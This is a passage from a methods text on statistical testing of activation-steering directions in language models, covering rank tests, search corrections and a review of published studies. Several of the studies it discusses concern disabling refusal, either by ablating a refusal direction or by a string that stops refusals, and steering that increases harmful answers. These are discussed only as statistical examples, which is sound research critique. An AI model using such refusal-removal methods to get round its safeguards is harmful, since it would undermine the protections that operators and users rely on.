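Several tests that are each too small to reach significance can reach it together. Suppose a researcher has one target direction for sycophancy and another for refusal, and draws five new controls for each. If neither target is better than its controls, the chance that both rank first is 1/6 × 1/6, or 0.028. If both do rank first, the combined result is significant at the 5% level with ten controls in total. This is evidence that at least one target is better than its controls, but it doesn't identify which one.

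If some targets don't rank first, the researcher can add the ranks. Suppose the targets in three models rank first, first and second, each against five controls, for a sum of 4. Of the 216 equally likely combinations of ranks, four have a sum of 4 or less, so the p-value is 4/216, or 0.019.

Fisher's method, a common formula for combining p-values, would give 0.15 for the same ranks. It compares −2 Σ ln p with a chi-squared distribution, which assumes that each p-value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five controls, each p-value can take only six values, the smallest about 0.17, so the formula is much too cautious, a problem that counting the combinations avoids.

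Multiplying the probabilities requires independent tests, and tests that share controls are not independent. Suppose two unrelated targets for the same behaviour are compared with the same five controls. If the targets are no better than the controls, all seven effects are exchangeable, and the targets have the two largest effects with probability 1/21, or 0.048, instead of 1/36, or 0.028. The probability is higher because both targets benefit if the five controls happen to be weak. With three targets it is 1/56 instead of 1/216, almost four times as high. Reusing a random seed can lead to shared controls by accident, because it often reproduces the same directions in every experiment on a layer. Shared controls also matter for procedures that limit the proportion of false discoveries.

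Using new controls for each test solves the problem. If that isn't practical and the study tests one direction on several behaviours, the researcher can average each direction's standardised effects across the behaviours and rank the target's average among the controls' averages. This single test is valid with shared controls, but with five of them its p-value still can't fall below 1/6. The betting test leads to the same conclusion. When the target beats all five controls, a bet of one dollar can become six. The researcher can multiply the results of two independent tests to get 36, but Fischer and Ramdas average the results of dependent tests, which leaves six.

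New controls also don't remove a flaw that all the targets share, such as a positive answer that always begins with "No". Combining the results would then lower the p-value without making the concept claim more credible.

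## Correcting for a search over layers and coefficients

The rank test gives a valid p-value if the researcher fixed the layer and coefficient before seeing any effects. Many steering studies instead try a direction at many settings (combinations of layer and coefficient) and report the one that worked best. Suppose a target direction is no better than its controls and has a 5% chance of passing at each setting. With 20 independent settings, the chance that it passes at least once is

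1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows the same kind of error in an untrained language model, BERT with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people. Standard methods found regions that seemed to respond, because the analysis didn't correct for the number of places tested. The 2025 study ran 300 sentences from film reviews through the model, averaged the activations over each sentence, and correlated every principal component at every layer with the sentiment label. Some of the correlations had p-values below 0.05. With 12 layers and, say, 20 components per layer, chance alone would produce about 12 such correlations in 240 tests. According to the paper, the correlations it found would probably not survive a correction for the number of tests.

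Correcting for the number of tests wouldn't have removed the study's other false lead, which came from the choice of baseline. A classifier trained on the random model's activations predicted sentiment better than guessing. Every layer of the trained BERT also beat guessing, but none was significantly better than 100 copies of the model with new random weights.

### How correlated settings change the problem

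Results at different steering settings are rarely independent. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, and different coefficients at one layer use the same vector. A direction that does well at one setting tends to do well at similar ones, so it has fewer separate chances to succeed by luck than there are settings.

The table shows how much this matters for 20 settings, assuming normally distributed effects and the same correlation between every pair of settings. The Bonferroni correction in the third column tests each setting at 5%/20, or 0.25%. The last column gives the threshold that makes the overall false-alarm rate exactly 5%.

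| Correlation between settings | False alarms without correction | False alarms with Bonferroni | Standard deviations needed at the best setting for an exact 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4.9% | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 34% | 3.3% | 2.6 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 1.1% | 2.2 |
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 1.6 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the uncorrected test gives nearly three times as many false alarms as it should. Bonferroni is much too strict at that correlation, because it requires 2.8 standard deviations regardless of the correlation.

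### Why controls at the best setting are not enough

Running controls only at the target's best setting doesn't correct for the search. Suppose the target's effects at the 20 settings are independent and equally variable, and the researcher runs 19 controls at the setting where the target's effect was largest. If the target comes from the same distribution as the controls, the 39 effects, 20 from the target and one from each control, are exchangeable. The largest belongs to the target with probability 20/39, so the false-alarm rate is 51%.

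Adding controls makes this slightly worse. The rate rises from 61% with 99 controls toward 64% as the number grows, because extra controls only give a more precise estimate of how unusual the target is at the setting where it looks most unusual.

In *Topological Steering*, Guérand and Nguyen (2026) built a refusal direction from clusters of activations and measured how much better it separated harmful from harmless prompts than the ordinary difference of means did. In each of six models, they tried layers 8 to 20 and reported the layer with the largest gain. This selection makes the result hard to interpret. All six gains were positive, but five were 0.018 or less.

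If the new direction were no better than the old one, the gain at any layer would be about as likely to be negative as positive. If the 13 layers were independent, the best gain would be positive in all six models 99.9% of the time, but if they were perfectly correlated, this would happen only one time in 64. Six positive gains could therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how correlated the layers are, which the paper doesn't estimate.

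For one model, Guérand and Nguyen also reran the winning configuration with five random seeds. The gain averaged 0.0092, with a 95% interval from 0.0065 to 0.0119. So the configuration gives a similar gain when rerun, but the interval doesn't account for the search that found the configuration. The five runs were also part of that search, since the researchers used them to discard unstable candidates.

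### Bonferroni, Holm and the resolution floor

The Bonferroni correction works because the chance that at least one of K tests gives a false alarm can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. If each test uses a threshold of α/K, the sum is α, however the tests are correlated. Multiplying every p-value by K and comparing the result with α is equivalent.

For a rank test, the difficulty is that the smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1). To reach α/K, the number of controls must be at least

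m = K/α − 1

A search over 32 layers and eight coefficients has 256 settings, so a test at the 5% level needs 5,119 controls. Running every control at every setting would take about 1.3 million passes through the prompts. At the 1% level, the test needs 25,599 controls.

Much smaller searches run into the same limit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* made a similar comparison between BERT and 100 random copies, and found that only BERT's middle layers encoded parts of speech significantly better than the copies did. With 100 copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101. A Bonferroni correction for 12 layers would raise it to 12/101, or about 0.12, so no layer could have met the usual 0.05 threshold.

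Holm's method gives the same protection against false positives as Bonferroni and never rejects fewer hypotheses. The researcher sorts the K p-values, compares the smallest with α/K, the next with α/(K − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The smallest p-value still has to reach α/K, so Holm's method doesn't reduce the number of controls needed to reject even one hypothesis.

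Luo and colleagues ran into this limit with only three tests, one for each null family. Their initial screen used 100 directions per family, so the smallest possible p-value was 1/101, obtained when no control matched the target. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by three, which gives 3/101, or 0.0297, so no result could have passed their 1% threshold.

They then simulated the audit with more draws, requiring a power of at least 0.90. The simulated power was 0.887 with 199 draws and 0.947 with 299. These figures can't be the chance of passing the three-family test at 1%, because the lowest possible adjusted p-value with 199 draws is 3/200, or 0.015. With 299 draws it is exactly 0.01, which still fails because the study required a value below 0.01. The final audit used 320 draws, which lowers the minimum to 3/321, or 0.0093.

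That audit used Holm's method to correct the p-values for its three control families. Two families had no exceedances, so their raw p-values were 1/321, and multiplying by three gave 0.0093 for both. The label-shuffled family had four exceedances and a raw p-value of 5/321. Holm's method multiplies the largest p-value by one, so this one stayed at 0.0156 and failed. It would have passed with two exceedances.

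Testing a target again with more controls can raise the false-alarm rate, but increasing the number from 100 to 320 didn't, because no target could have passed the screen.

The correction may also have been unnecessary for the study's main verdict, because Luo and colleagues required the target to beat all three families. If any one family's null hypothesis is true, the chance of passing all three tests is at most the chance of passing that one, which is 1%. A correction is needed when a claim requires only one success among several tests, or when each family's result is reported as a separate finding. Without Holm's method, 100 draws per family would have been just enough, though the test against the label-shuffled family would still have failed.

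### Ranking each direction's best result

The max statistic avoids the conflict with the resolution floor because the researcher runs each control through the same full search as the target. The researcher then keeps each control's best result and ranks the target's best result among those.

1. List every layer and coefficient in the search before looking at any effects.
2. Measure the effect of the target and of each of the m controls at every setting, on the same prompts.
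3. Standardise the effects within each setting. If Yⱼₛ is the effect of direction j at setting s, compute zⱼₛ = (Yⱼₛ − Ȳₛ)/sₛ, where Ȳₛ and sₛ are the mean and standard deviation over all m + 1 directions, including the target.
4. For each direction, keep only the largest value, Mⱼ = max zⱼₛ over all settings.
5. Count the controls whose Mⱼ is at least as large as the target's. If there are b of them, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1).

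Suppose the target's standardised effects at layers 10, 15 and 20 are 1.2, 2.9 and 0.8, and one control's are 3.1, −0.2 and 0.5. The control counts as an exceedance because its largest effect, 3.1 at layer 10, is greater than the target's largest, 2.9 at layer 15. This is true even though the target's effect is much larger than the control's at layer 15, because a researcher who ran the same search on the control would have reported its effect at layer 10.

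Brain-imaging researchers use the same method to test thousands of locations at once. *Connectivity-based fixel enhancement* explains that at least one false positive occurs exactly when the largest value in the image crosses the threshold. A threshold that the largest value rarely crosses by chance therefore keeps the chance of any false positive low across all the tests.

Nineteen controls are enough for the 5% level because this is a single test that compares one number per direction, its best value across the 256 settings. The search gives the target no advantage because every control is searched over the same settings. There is no need to estimate the correlation between settings, because it affects the controls' best values in the same way as the target's.

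| Method for 256 settings, 5% level | Controls | Control runs through the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One setting, fixed beforehand | 19 | 19 |
| Bonferroni | 5,119 | 1,310,464 |
| Max statistic | 19 | 4,864 |
| Max statistic | 99 | 25,344 |

The target direction takes another 256 runs. With 100 prompts, the 19 controls require 486,400 prompt evaluations. That is feasible when the metric is the difference in log probability between two fixed answers, but usually not when generated text has to be graded. The simplest way to reduce the number of runs is to search fewer settings. Eight layers and three coefficients make 24 settings, which need only 456 control runs.

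If the researcher has fixed the means and standard deviations in advance, using a separate pilot set of random directions, they can also stop searching a control's settings as soon as one of its values reaches the target's best, because that control already counts as an exceedance, whatever its values at the remaining settings.

Standardising matters because large coefficients produce more variable effects than small ones. Without it, nearly all the best values would come from the largest coefficient, and a real effect at a moderate one would be hard to detect. The overall test would still be valid, since the same formula applies to every direction. With few controls, the formula in step 3 limits how large a standardised value can be. Among 20 directions, no value can be more than 4.25 standard deviations above the mean, however large the effect, because an extreme value also inflates the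 standard deviation. Researchers can avoid this limit by using a pilot set, or by dividing each direction's effect by its own standard error over prompts, as brain-imaging studies do when they use t statistics.

The same calculation can show which settings worked. *Accelerated estimation and permutation inference for ACE modeling*, a paper on brain imaging in twins, compares each location's value with the distribution of the maxima. With 19 steering controls, the target is significant at the 5% level at every setting where its standardised effect exceeds the largest control maximum.

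Another version of the method keeps each direction's smallest p-value instead of its largest effect. *Power and Stability Properties of Resampling-Based Multiple Testing Procedures* attributes both versions to Westfall and Young. The p-values are already on a common scale, so they don't need standardising, but *Permutation inference for the general linear model* warns that their discreteness can cause a considerable loss of power. A steering search can lose all its power this way. With 20 directions and 256 independent settings, practically every direction ranks first in at least one setting. The directions then all tie with a smallest p-value of 0.05, so the final p-value is 1. Even with 100 directions, about 92% would rank first at least once.

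### Using the same shuffle at every layer

Each label-shuffled control needs to use the same shuffled labels at every layer. For example, the researcher flips the same pairs at layer 10 as at layer 11, and refits the direction at each layer.

Shuffling the labels anew at every layer would make each control's effects nearly independent between layers, while the target's effects, which all come from the same labels, would stay correlated. Each control would then have more separate chances to reach a high value than the target. In the earlier example with 20 settings and a correlation of 0.9, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 1%, and the test would miss real effects for the same reason that a Bonferroni correction does.

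Gilron, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2016) follow this rule in *What's in a pattern?*, a brain-imaging study of responses to human voices. They tested a cluster of 27 neighbouring points centred on each of 32,482 locations. For each shuffled map, they applied the same shuffle at every location, so the controls kept the noise that neighbouring locations share.

Breaking the correlation between layers can make a test too lenient. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tests whether a score computed for each layer predicts how well steering works there. The rank correlation was 0.777, and none of 10,000 shuffles of the steering effects within each family of data matched it. But both quantities may change gradually with depth, and two smooth curves can easily correlate by chance. Independent shuffling destroys the smoothness, so the shuffled correlations cluster too closely around zero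 and the p-value is too small.

The paper acknowledges that its shuffles don't preserve this similarity between layers, and relies on a second analysis that controls for layer number and finds a correlation of 0.507 (p < 10⁻⁹, 130 data points). This control removes a straight-line trend with depth, but neighbouring layers can still resemble each other, so the 130 points probably carry less information than the p-value calculation assumes. A shuffle that moved all of a family's effects along the layers by the same random amount would preserve most of the similarity.

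Isotropic controls have no labels to reuse, but they should also be related across layers in the same way as the target. One solution is to apply a single random rotation to the target's vectors from all layers. Each rotated vector is isotropic, and the cosines between layers don't change. The researcher can write the 32 layer vectors as combinations of 32 perpendicular unit vectors, then replace those with 32 random perpendicular unit vectors, which avoids computing a full 4,096-dimensional rotation.

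### Choosing the setting on separate data

A researcher can avoid having to correct for the search by choosing the setting on one set of prompts and testing it once on another. A setting that did well on the first set by luck has no advantage on the second. Eftekharizadeh used three sets of questions, one to develop the methods, one to fix the remaining choices, such as where to intervene, and one for a single final analysis. The rules didn't allow replacing an estimator that failed on the final set, because trying estimators until one succeeds is also a search.

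Testing on new prompts is enough to show that steering changes the model's answers, but it removes only part of the problem when the claim is that the target stands out among control directions. A direction's effect varies between layers partly because of the prompts and partly because the direction really works better at some layers. A random direction also has a best layer, and its advantage there will persist on new prompts.

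In the earlier example, 19 controls at the target's best setting gave a false-alarm rate of 51%. Testing on new prompts would leave that rate unchanged if all the variation between settings came from the directions, and would lower it to 5% if all the variation were prompt noise. Real cases fall in between. With the standard deviations used earlier, 5 points between directions and 50 between prompts, half the variance in an average over 100 selection prompts would come from the directions.

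Whenever the choice of setting depended on the target's steering effect, each control should therefore go through the same search on the selection prompts and use its own best setting in the final test. This takes fewer evaluations than the max statistic if the selection set is small. With 20 selection prompts, 200 test prompts, 256 settings and 19 controls, the target and controls need 106,400 prompt evaluations in total, compared with 1,024,000 for the max statistic on all 200 test prompts. However, a search on only 20 prompts will often miss a direction's best setting.

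Controls at a single setting are enough if the setting was chosen without using the target direction's effect. The researcher might take the layer from an earlier paper on a different behaviour, or always steer halfway through the model. Eftekharizadeh chose the site by how well it represented the hint, not by the intervention's outcome. Luo and colleagues set each coefficient from the KL divergence on neutral prompts. For their later positive controls, they chose the layer by leave-one-out coherence, which measures how well the examples agree on a direction and uses only the data that built the vectors.

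Even those criteria may need to be reapplied to label-shuffled controls. Coherence depends on which member of each pair counts as positive, so a shuffled dataset might be most coherent at a different layer. A strict test would choose the layer again after each shuffle. This takes little compute because it needs only stored activations.

Without a repeat of the search for each control direction, the target's rank at its best setting still estimates the share of control directions that would do as well at that layer and coefficient. It doesn't show how often a control would do as well at its own best setting from the same search.

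### Many targets and one set of controls

A study may also test many directions, such as 100 sparse autoencoder features that might affect sycophancy. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would then require 1,999 controls. It keeps the chance of even one false positive to at most 5%, which may be stricter than an exploratory study needs.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The researcher sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

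p₍ₖ₎ ≤ kα/K

The k target directions with the smallest p-values then pass. The threshold is easier to reach when many targets have small p-values. If 20 out of 100 targets have no exceedances, 99 controls are enough for all 20 to pass at a false discovery rate of 5%. If 10 have none, 199 controls are enough, but if only one has none, it again needs 1,999.

Running separate controls for each target would take a lot of compute, so a study would usually compare all targets with the same set of controls, which makes the p-values dependent. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) studies the same situation in outlier detection, where many new observations share one reference sample. Its p-values come from the rank formula used here, with the reference sample in place of the controls.

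They prove that the dependence is positive regression dependence. As Angelopoulos and colleagues define it, a larger p-value for one worthless target never makes it less likely that the p-values as a group are large. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps its guarantee under this kind of dependence, so the targets can share controls.

Fisher's method for combining p-values doesn't have this protection. Bates and colleagues show that with n controls, the p-values of two targets that are no different from the controls have a correlation of only 1/(n + 2), but the effect of this correlation accumulates over many targets. In a large study with three times as many targets as controls, a nominal 5% test for whether any target differs from the controls gives a false alarm 20.5% of the time.

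The false discovery rate guarantee holds on average over the control sets that the study might have drawn, but an unlucky set can affect the results for every target. With 99 controls, the true false-alarm rate of an ordinary 5% test lies between about 1.7% and 10% for 95% of control sets. With 999 controls, the range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.4%. A laboratory that plans to reuse one control set for years therefore has a reason to make it large, even if a small one would be valid for a single study. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of control sets, such as 90%.

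Targets can share controls only if they use the same layer, prompts, behaviour score and strength, since a control matched to one target's KL divergence may be too weak for another. The proof also assumes that worthless targets are independent draws, which is doubtful for features that point in nearly the same direction. Label-shuffled controls are made from one target's examples, so other targets can't share them. If each target has its own search over settings, its p-value from the max statistic can go into the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure like any other.

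### Choices that are easy to overlook

A researcher who tries several behaviour scores and reports the best one has run a search, just as if they had tried several layers or coefficients. The choice of score can determine whether an effect appears. For the social-norm vectors of Gao and colleagues, the effect was similarly large with the original letters, whole words and what they call opaque answers, but averaged zero with the letters reversed. They reported all four results. If they had published only the whole-word result, readers would have missed the most informative comparison.

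Judges can differ just as much. Guérand and Nguyen scored the answers to 104 harmful prompts in three ways. Steering raised the share of harmful answers from 51.0% to 69.2% under Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, but from 1.0% to 2.9% (two more prompts) under the HarmBench classifier. The third method, matching against a list of refusal phrases, counted one more answer without a refusal. They had picked the final configuration from a shortlist by summing each candidate's gains under the first two judges, apparently on the same prompts, so the reported gains partly result from that choice.

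One protection is to set a minimum standard for the judge in advance. Luo and colleagues required their automatic judge to reach an F1 score (a measure of agreement with human raters) of at least 0.80. It reached 0.562, so they treated every result that depended on it as descriptive. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the judge's overall quality rating fell from 92.2% to 85.9% with steering, while the human raters found that the model corrected mistaken users more often. These ratings measure different things, but a researcher who chose between them afterwards could have reported either an improvement or a decline.

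The prompts and the model can also be part of the search. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* chose between two models in a pilot experiment, then included the pilot's 30 seeds among the 100 in its main experiment. Using only new seeds would have kept the data used to choose the model out of the final test. Eftekharizadeh also rules out raising the strength of an intervention until the text changes, because this is a search over strengths even if the researcher sees it as a check that the code works.

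A researcher may also choose the sign of the coefficient by trying both adding and subtracting the target and keeping whichever moves the behaviour in the intended direction. They then need to try both signs for every control and keep the better result in the same way. *EEG-Response Consistency across Subjects in an Active Oddball Task*, a study of brain responses to unusual sounds, records the most positive and most negative values from each shuffle, then compares positive results with the positive extremes and negative results with the negative ones. At the 5% level, a two-sided test takes 39 controls if it treats the two sides separately and 19 if it ranks results by absolute value.

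The max statistic can include any of these choices that the researcher can list. Testing 256 settings with two signs and three scores gives 1,536 combinations. Bonferroni would need 30,719 controls, while the max statistic still needs 19. The extra scores only require grading the same outputs again, but the second sign doubles the number of runs.

Informal decisions, such as rewriting the contrast pairs after a disappointing first vector, are harder to correct for. The researcher often can't say what would have happened with a control in the target's place, so the search can't be repeated with the controls. The remaining option is to freeze the whole procedure, including how the vector is built, and apply it once to a model or behaviour not used to develop it.

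## How published interpretability papers have handled control directions

Researchers were already testing whether a concept direction could arise by chance before they began steering chatbots. Several papers that popularized steering had no such test, or used random vectors without reporting how many. Some studies from 2026 rank the target direction among hundreds of control directions.

### Concept vectors in image classifiers

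Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). They used it to measure, for example, how much stripes matter when a network recognises zebras. They trained a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on striped photos from those on random photos, and took the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. The TCAV score is the share of zebra photos for which steering along that vector with a coefficient close to zero would raise the network's output for "zebra".

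Kim and colleagues pointed out that a random set of photos would also produce a vector, so they retrained the classifier, typically 500 times, with the same concept photos and different random ones each time. They used a two-sided t test, with a Bonferroni correction for two hypotheses, to check whether the average score differed from 0.5, and reported only the vectors that passed.

The 500 vectors are refits of the target, though, and not control directions. A simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose the "striped" photos are really just another random batch, of the same size as the others. Let each vector be a difference of means,

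vᵢ = a − bᵢ

where a is the mean activation of the supposedly striped photos and bᵢ is the mean of random batch i. Suppose also that the "zebra" output has the same gradient g for every zebra photo. Run i then gives a score of 1 if a·g is greater than bᵢ·g, and 0 otherwise. The average over 500 runs is therefore the share of random batches that a·g exceeds.

Because *a* also comes from a random batch, it is equally likely to have any rank among them, and the average score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The t test rejects a mean of 0.5 whenever the average is below about 0.45 or above about 0.55. A meaningless set of photos would therefore pass about 90% of the time, and more runs would raise that rate. In this simplified case, a rank test at the one-sided 5% level would require an average of about 0.95, because only about 5% of random batches would score that high.

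The t test can still remove a concept whose score depends on which random photos the researchers used. For example, it removed a high score for dots in zebra photos at one layer. But it can't show that striped photos score higher than an arbitrary set would. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that comes closer to showing this, in which a t test compares the concept's score with scores for random images instead of with 0.5.

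The correction was also small for the number of tests. In an appendix, Kim and colleagues chart results for one network across ten layers and three or four concepts for each class of image, which makes 30 or 40 combinations per class.

### Random vectors without a count

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to make LLaMA 7B answer questions more truthfully. They chose the 48 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones. In each head, they shifted the activation by α standard deviations along a chosen direction. They scored the results by multiplying the rate of truthful answers by the rate of informative ones, so a model couldn't score well by declining to comment.

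| Direction | Best α | Score | KL divergence from the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | n/a | 30.5% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 0.02 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 0.27 |

Li and colleagues searched for the best steering strength α separately for each type of direction, so the random direction was also tested at its best strength. This protects against a bias that many later studies have. They chose the heads by how accurately probes classified answers rather than by steering effect, so using the same heads for the controls gives the target direction little advantage.

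Both directions were applied at an α of 20, but the difference of means changed the model's output about 13 times as much as the random direction did, measured by KL divergence. If KL divergence grows with the square of α, the random direction would have needed an α of roughly 70 to match it. The random direction's low score at 20 therefore doesn't rule out a larger effect at equal KL divergence.

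The paper also does not report the number of random directions. A random intervention needs a vector for each of the 48 heads, but those 48 vectors produce one score and count as one control. An appendix gives standard deviations over five runs, and the standard deviation for the random direction is about a twelfth of that for the target. The resolution floor is 0.17 if each run used new random vectors, which would make five controls, or 0.5 if all five runs used the same vectors, which would make one.

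Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, built vectors from a single pair of prompts, such as "Anger" and "Calm". For controls, they drew vectors from a normal distribution and scaled them to match the anger vector's length at each token. At the anger vector's original length, a random vector had little visible effect on GPT-2-XL's text. At ten times that length, the text changed noticeably but remained about as coherent as before.

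They also measured the KL divergence on dozens of prompts and found that the anger vector changed the output less than a random vector of equal length. Matching by length often makes a fitted vector the stronger intervention, but it didn't here. However, KL divergence doesn't measure how angry the output became. The evidence that random vectors don't produce anger comes from reading completions, and they don't report how many random vectors they used.

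Turner and colleagues also tried a vector built from a meaningless string of letters, "fdsajl; fs". When they scaled it to a length comparable to the anger vector's, GPT-2-XL's output stopped following English syntax. The normally distributed vectors did not have this effect. This is only one example, but it fits the later finding that models are more sensitive to vectors built from activations than to isotropic ones. A study that used only isotropic controls would have underestimated how much a vector that represents no concept can change a model's output.

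Turner and colleagues chose the layer and coefficient for most of their vectors with a simple grid search, and they tried different prompt pairs until they found ones that worked. They report this and include a table of vectors that failed, but they did not run the same search for the random vectors.

### Two influential papers with large effects

Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer for contrastive activation addition by trying every layer on the 50 test questions for each behaviour, which makes the effect at the best layer look larger than it is. But the largest effects came at similar layers for all seven behaviours, around layer 13 in the 7B model. If the peaks were due to chance, they would probably have been scattered over the model's 32 layers. The agreement is good evidence that steering works best around that depth, but weaker evidence that the effect depends on these particular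 vectors, because random vectors might also have their largest effects there.

Arditi and colleagues compared 13 chat models with and without the refusal direction and reported standard errors over 100 prompts. In Llama 3 8B, ablating the direction lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%. They don't describe a random or label-shuffled control direction in the main text or the appendices.

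Ablating an isotropic control direction probably would not have lowered refusals by 94 percentage points, because it removes so little of the variance. The missing control therefore only slightly weakens the main result.

A more demanding control would repeat the process used to select the direction. Arditi and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones at each layer and each token position after the instruction. In Llama 3 8B, five token positions and 32 layers give 160 candidates. They picked the candidate whose ablation lowered refusals most on 32 validation prompts, considering only those that induced refusal when added, kept KL divergence below 0.1 on harmless prompts, and came from the first 80% of layers.

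A control could start from two sets of harmless instructions on different topics, produce its own 160 candidates and go through the same selection. Building and selecting a direction took about five minutes for models of up to 14 billion parameters and about an hour for larger ones. Nineteen such controls would take about an hour and a half in a small model and about 19 hours in a large one, plus the final test. The selection doesn't require generating any answers, since it uses the probability of a few words that begin a refusal.

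These controls would show whether any fitted direction can disable refusal when it is chosen by searching for the one that does so best. They wouldn't establish what the refusal direction represents. The harmful instructions came from collections such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, so the direction may include differences in style between the sources. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing easily named.

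"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" does use random controls elsewhere, to study a string of text that stops a model from refusing. For each of 128 prompts, it compares that string with a new random string of the same length. This separates the effect of the particular string from the effect of adding any string. Control directions serve the same purpose in steering experiments.

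They also checked whether the ablation damaged other abilities. On most standard tests, scores fell by less than one percentage point on average. Such tests can show that the ablation leaves other behaviours intact, but they don't show whether ablating a different direction would also reduce refusal.

The claim that refusal "is mediated by a single direction" can mean that removing one direction is enough to disable refusal, or that only one direction has this role. The ablations support the first reading in all 13 models but don't test the second. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) built a direction for each of 11 types of refusal, including refusals of unsafe requests, unclear requests and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions were geometrically distinct, but steering with any of them led to a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Ablation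 also left other components of refusal in place.

The relevant controls for the "only one direction" reading are other refusal directions, because a target direction could outperform every isotropic direction and still do no better than the ten other refusal directions.

### Injected concepts and empty trials

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* uses steering to test whether Anthropic's Claude models can detect changes to their own activations. The researchers told a model that they might inject "thoughts" into its activations, then added a concept vector and asked whether it noticed anything. One vector was the difference between activations on a prompt in capital letters and on a control prompt. When the researchers added the vector at a suitable layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time.

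The production models never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. This puts the 95% upper bound on their false-alarm rate at 3%, so a habit of answering "yes" can't explain a detection rate of 20%. But because these trials contain no vector, they can't show whether the models respond to the concept or to any disturbance of similar strength. Injecting vectors that carry no concept would test this.

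Requiring the model to name the concept helps with this, because a disturbance that only made the model say "yes" wouldn't lead it to the right word. It also makes other concept vectors useful as controls. For example, a researcher can count how often the model says "shouting" when a shouting vector is injected, then do the same for 19 other concept vectors. If the shouting vector produces the highest count, the p-value is 0.05. This would show that the answer depends on which vector the researcher added, though a vector might also produce the word "shouting" directly, without the model noticing the injection. The study's researchers therefore ask the model whether it notices an injected thought before asking what the thought is about.

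The researchers also tried several layers, and the most effective was about two thirds of the way through the model. Trials without an injection have no layer or strength to vary, so they can't correct for the search over layers and strengths. That would require testing control vectors at the same layers and strengths.

### Fifteen studies compared

The table covers these papers and nine studies from 2026. It is not a systematic sample and favours studies that describe their controls in detail, so its counts don't show how common each practice is. It lists the comparisons most relevant to each study's main claim, and some of the papers contain others.

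| Study | Comparison or null family | Controls per family | Resolution floor | Strength matching | Basis for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Fixed score of 0.5 | n/a | n/a | n/a | t test over 500 refits |
| Li and colleagues | Random | Not reported | Unknown | Separate search for each direction | Difference in score |
| Turner and colleagues | Random | Not reported | Unknown | Length | KL divergence and reading of text |
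| Panickssery and colleagues | Unsteered model and reversed vector | n/a | n/a | Same length when reversed | Average change over 50 questions |
| Arditi and colleagues | Unedited model | None | n/a | n/a | Standard errors over 100 prompts |
| *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* | Trials without injection | n/a | n/a | n/a | Rates over trials |
| *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* | Random | 1 | 0.50 | Same strengths | Sign-flip test over stories |
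| *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* | Random subspace | 1 | 0.50 | Dimensions and layers | Intervals over prompts |
| Deng | Random | 3 | 0.25 | Length | Binomial test over prompts |
| Eftekharizadeh | Covariance-matched and label-shuffled | 3 | 0.25 | Edit size measured, not matched | Intervals and a preset ratio of effects |
| Gao and colleagues | Random; covariance-matched | 5; 10 | 0.17; 0.09 | Length | Intervals and tests over prompts |
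| *Geometric Evolution Maps* | Random | 10 | 0.09 | Same ablation | Distance from the controls |
| Raj | Isotropic and label-shuffled | 20 | 0.048 | Length and KL divergence | Percentile of the controls |
| Jiang | Random; variance-matched | 500; 200 | 0.002; 0.005 | Variance, for the 200 | Rank, with Holm correction |
| Luo and colleagues | Isotropic, principal-component and label-shuffled | 320 | 0.003 | KL divergence | Rank, with Holm correction |

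Only three of the nine studies from 2026 have enough controls for a single target to pass a rank test at the 5% level. The other six can support their claims in other ways, such as by combining results from several models or behaviours. A small p-value in one of those six papers is usually calculated over prompts or generated texts, and can't come from the rank of a single target among its controls.

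Compute partly explains why some studies used few controls. The two studies with a single control generated long texts or fine-tuned a model for each condition. Jiang and Luo and colleagues, who used the most controls, mostly used measures that need less compute, such as task accuracy in small models and the difference in log probability between two answers. But Deng used token probabilities, which also need little compute, and had only three seeds, so compute doesn't explain every case.

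These studies took more care over the strength of their controls than over the number. Nearly all the 2026 studies matched some aspect of strength or measured the mismatch, even when they had too few controls for a rank test. The aspect varies, so "matched random controls" can mean equal length in one paper, equal KL divergence in another and an equal number of dimensions in a third. Readers need to know which aspect each paper matched before they can compare the results.

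Three studies used label-shuffled directions as controls, and each found them harder to beat than isotropic random directions. These results are a reason to doubt a claim about a concept that rests only on isotropic controls. However, three studies are too few to establish a general rule, and some shuffled directions do well only because they resemble the target.

Researchers have searched for settings in very different ways. Arditi and colleagues chose their direction on separate prompts, while Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer on the test questions. Li and colleagues searched over strengths separately for the random direction, but Raj ran the controls only at the settings that suited the target direction. Raj used 20 random directions and Li and colleagues used an unknown number, but Li and colleagues' directions had a better chance to show their largest effect, so the number of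 controls doesn't indicate how fair a comparison is.

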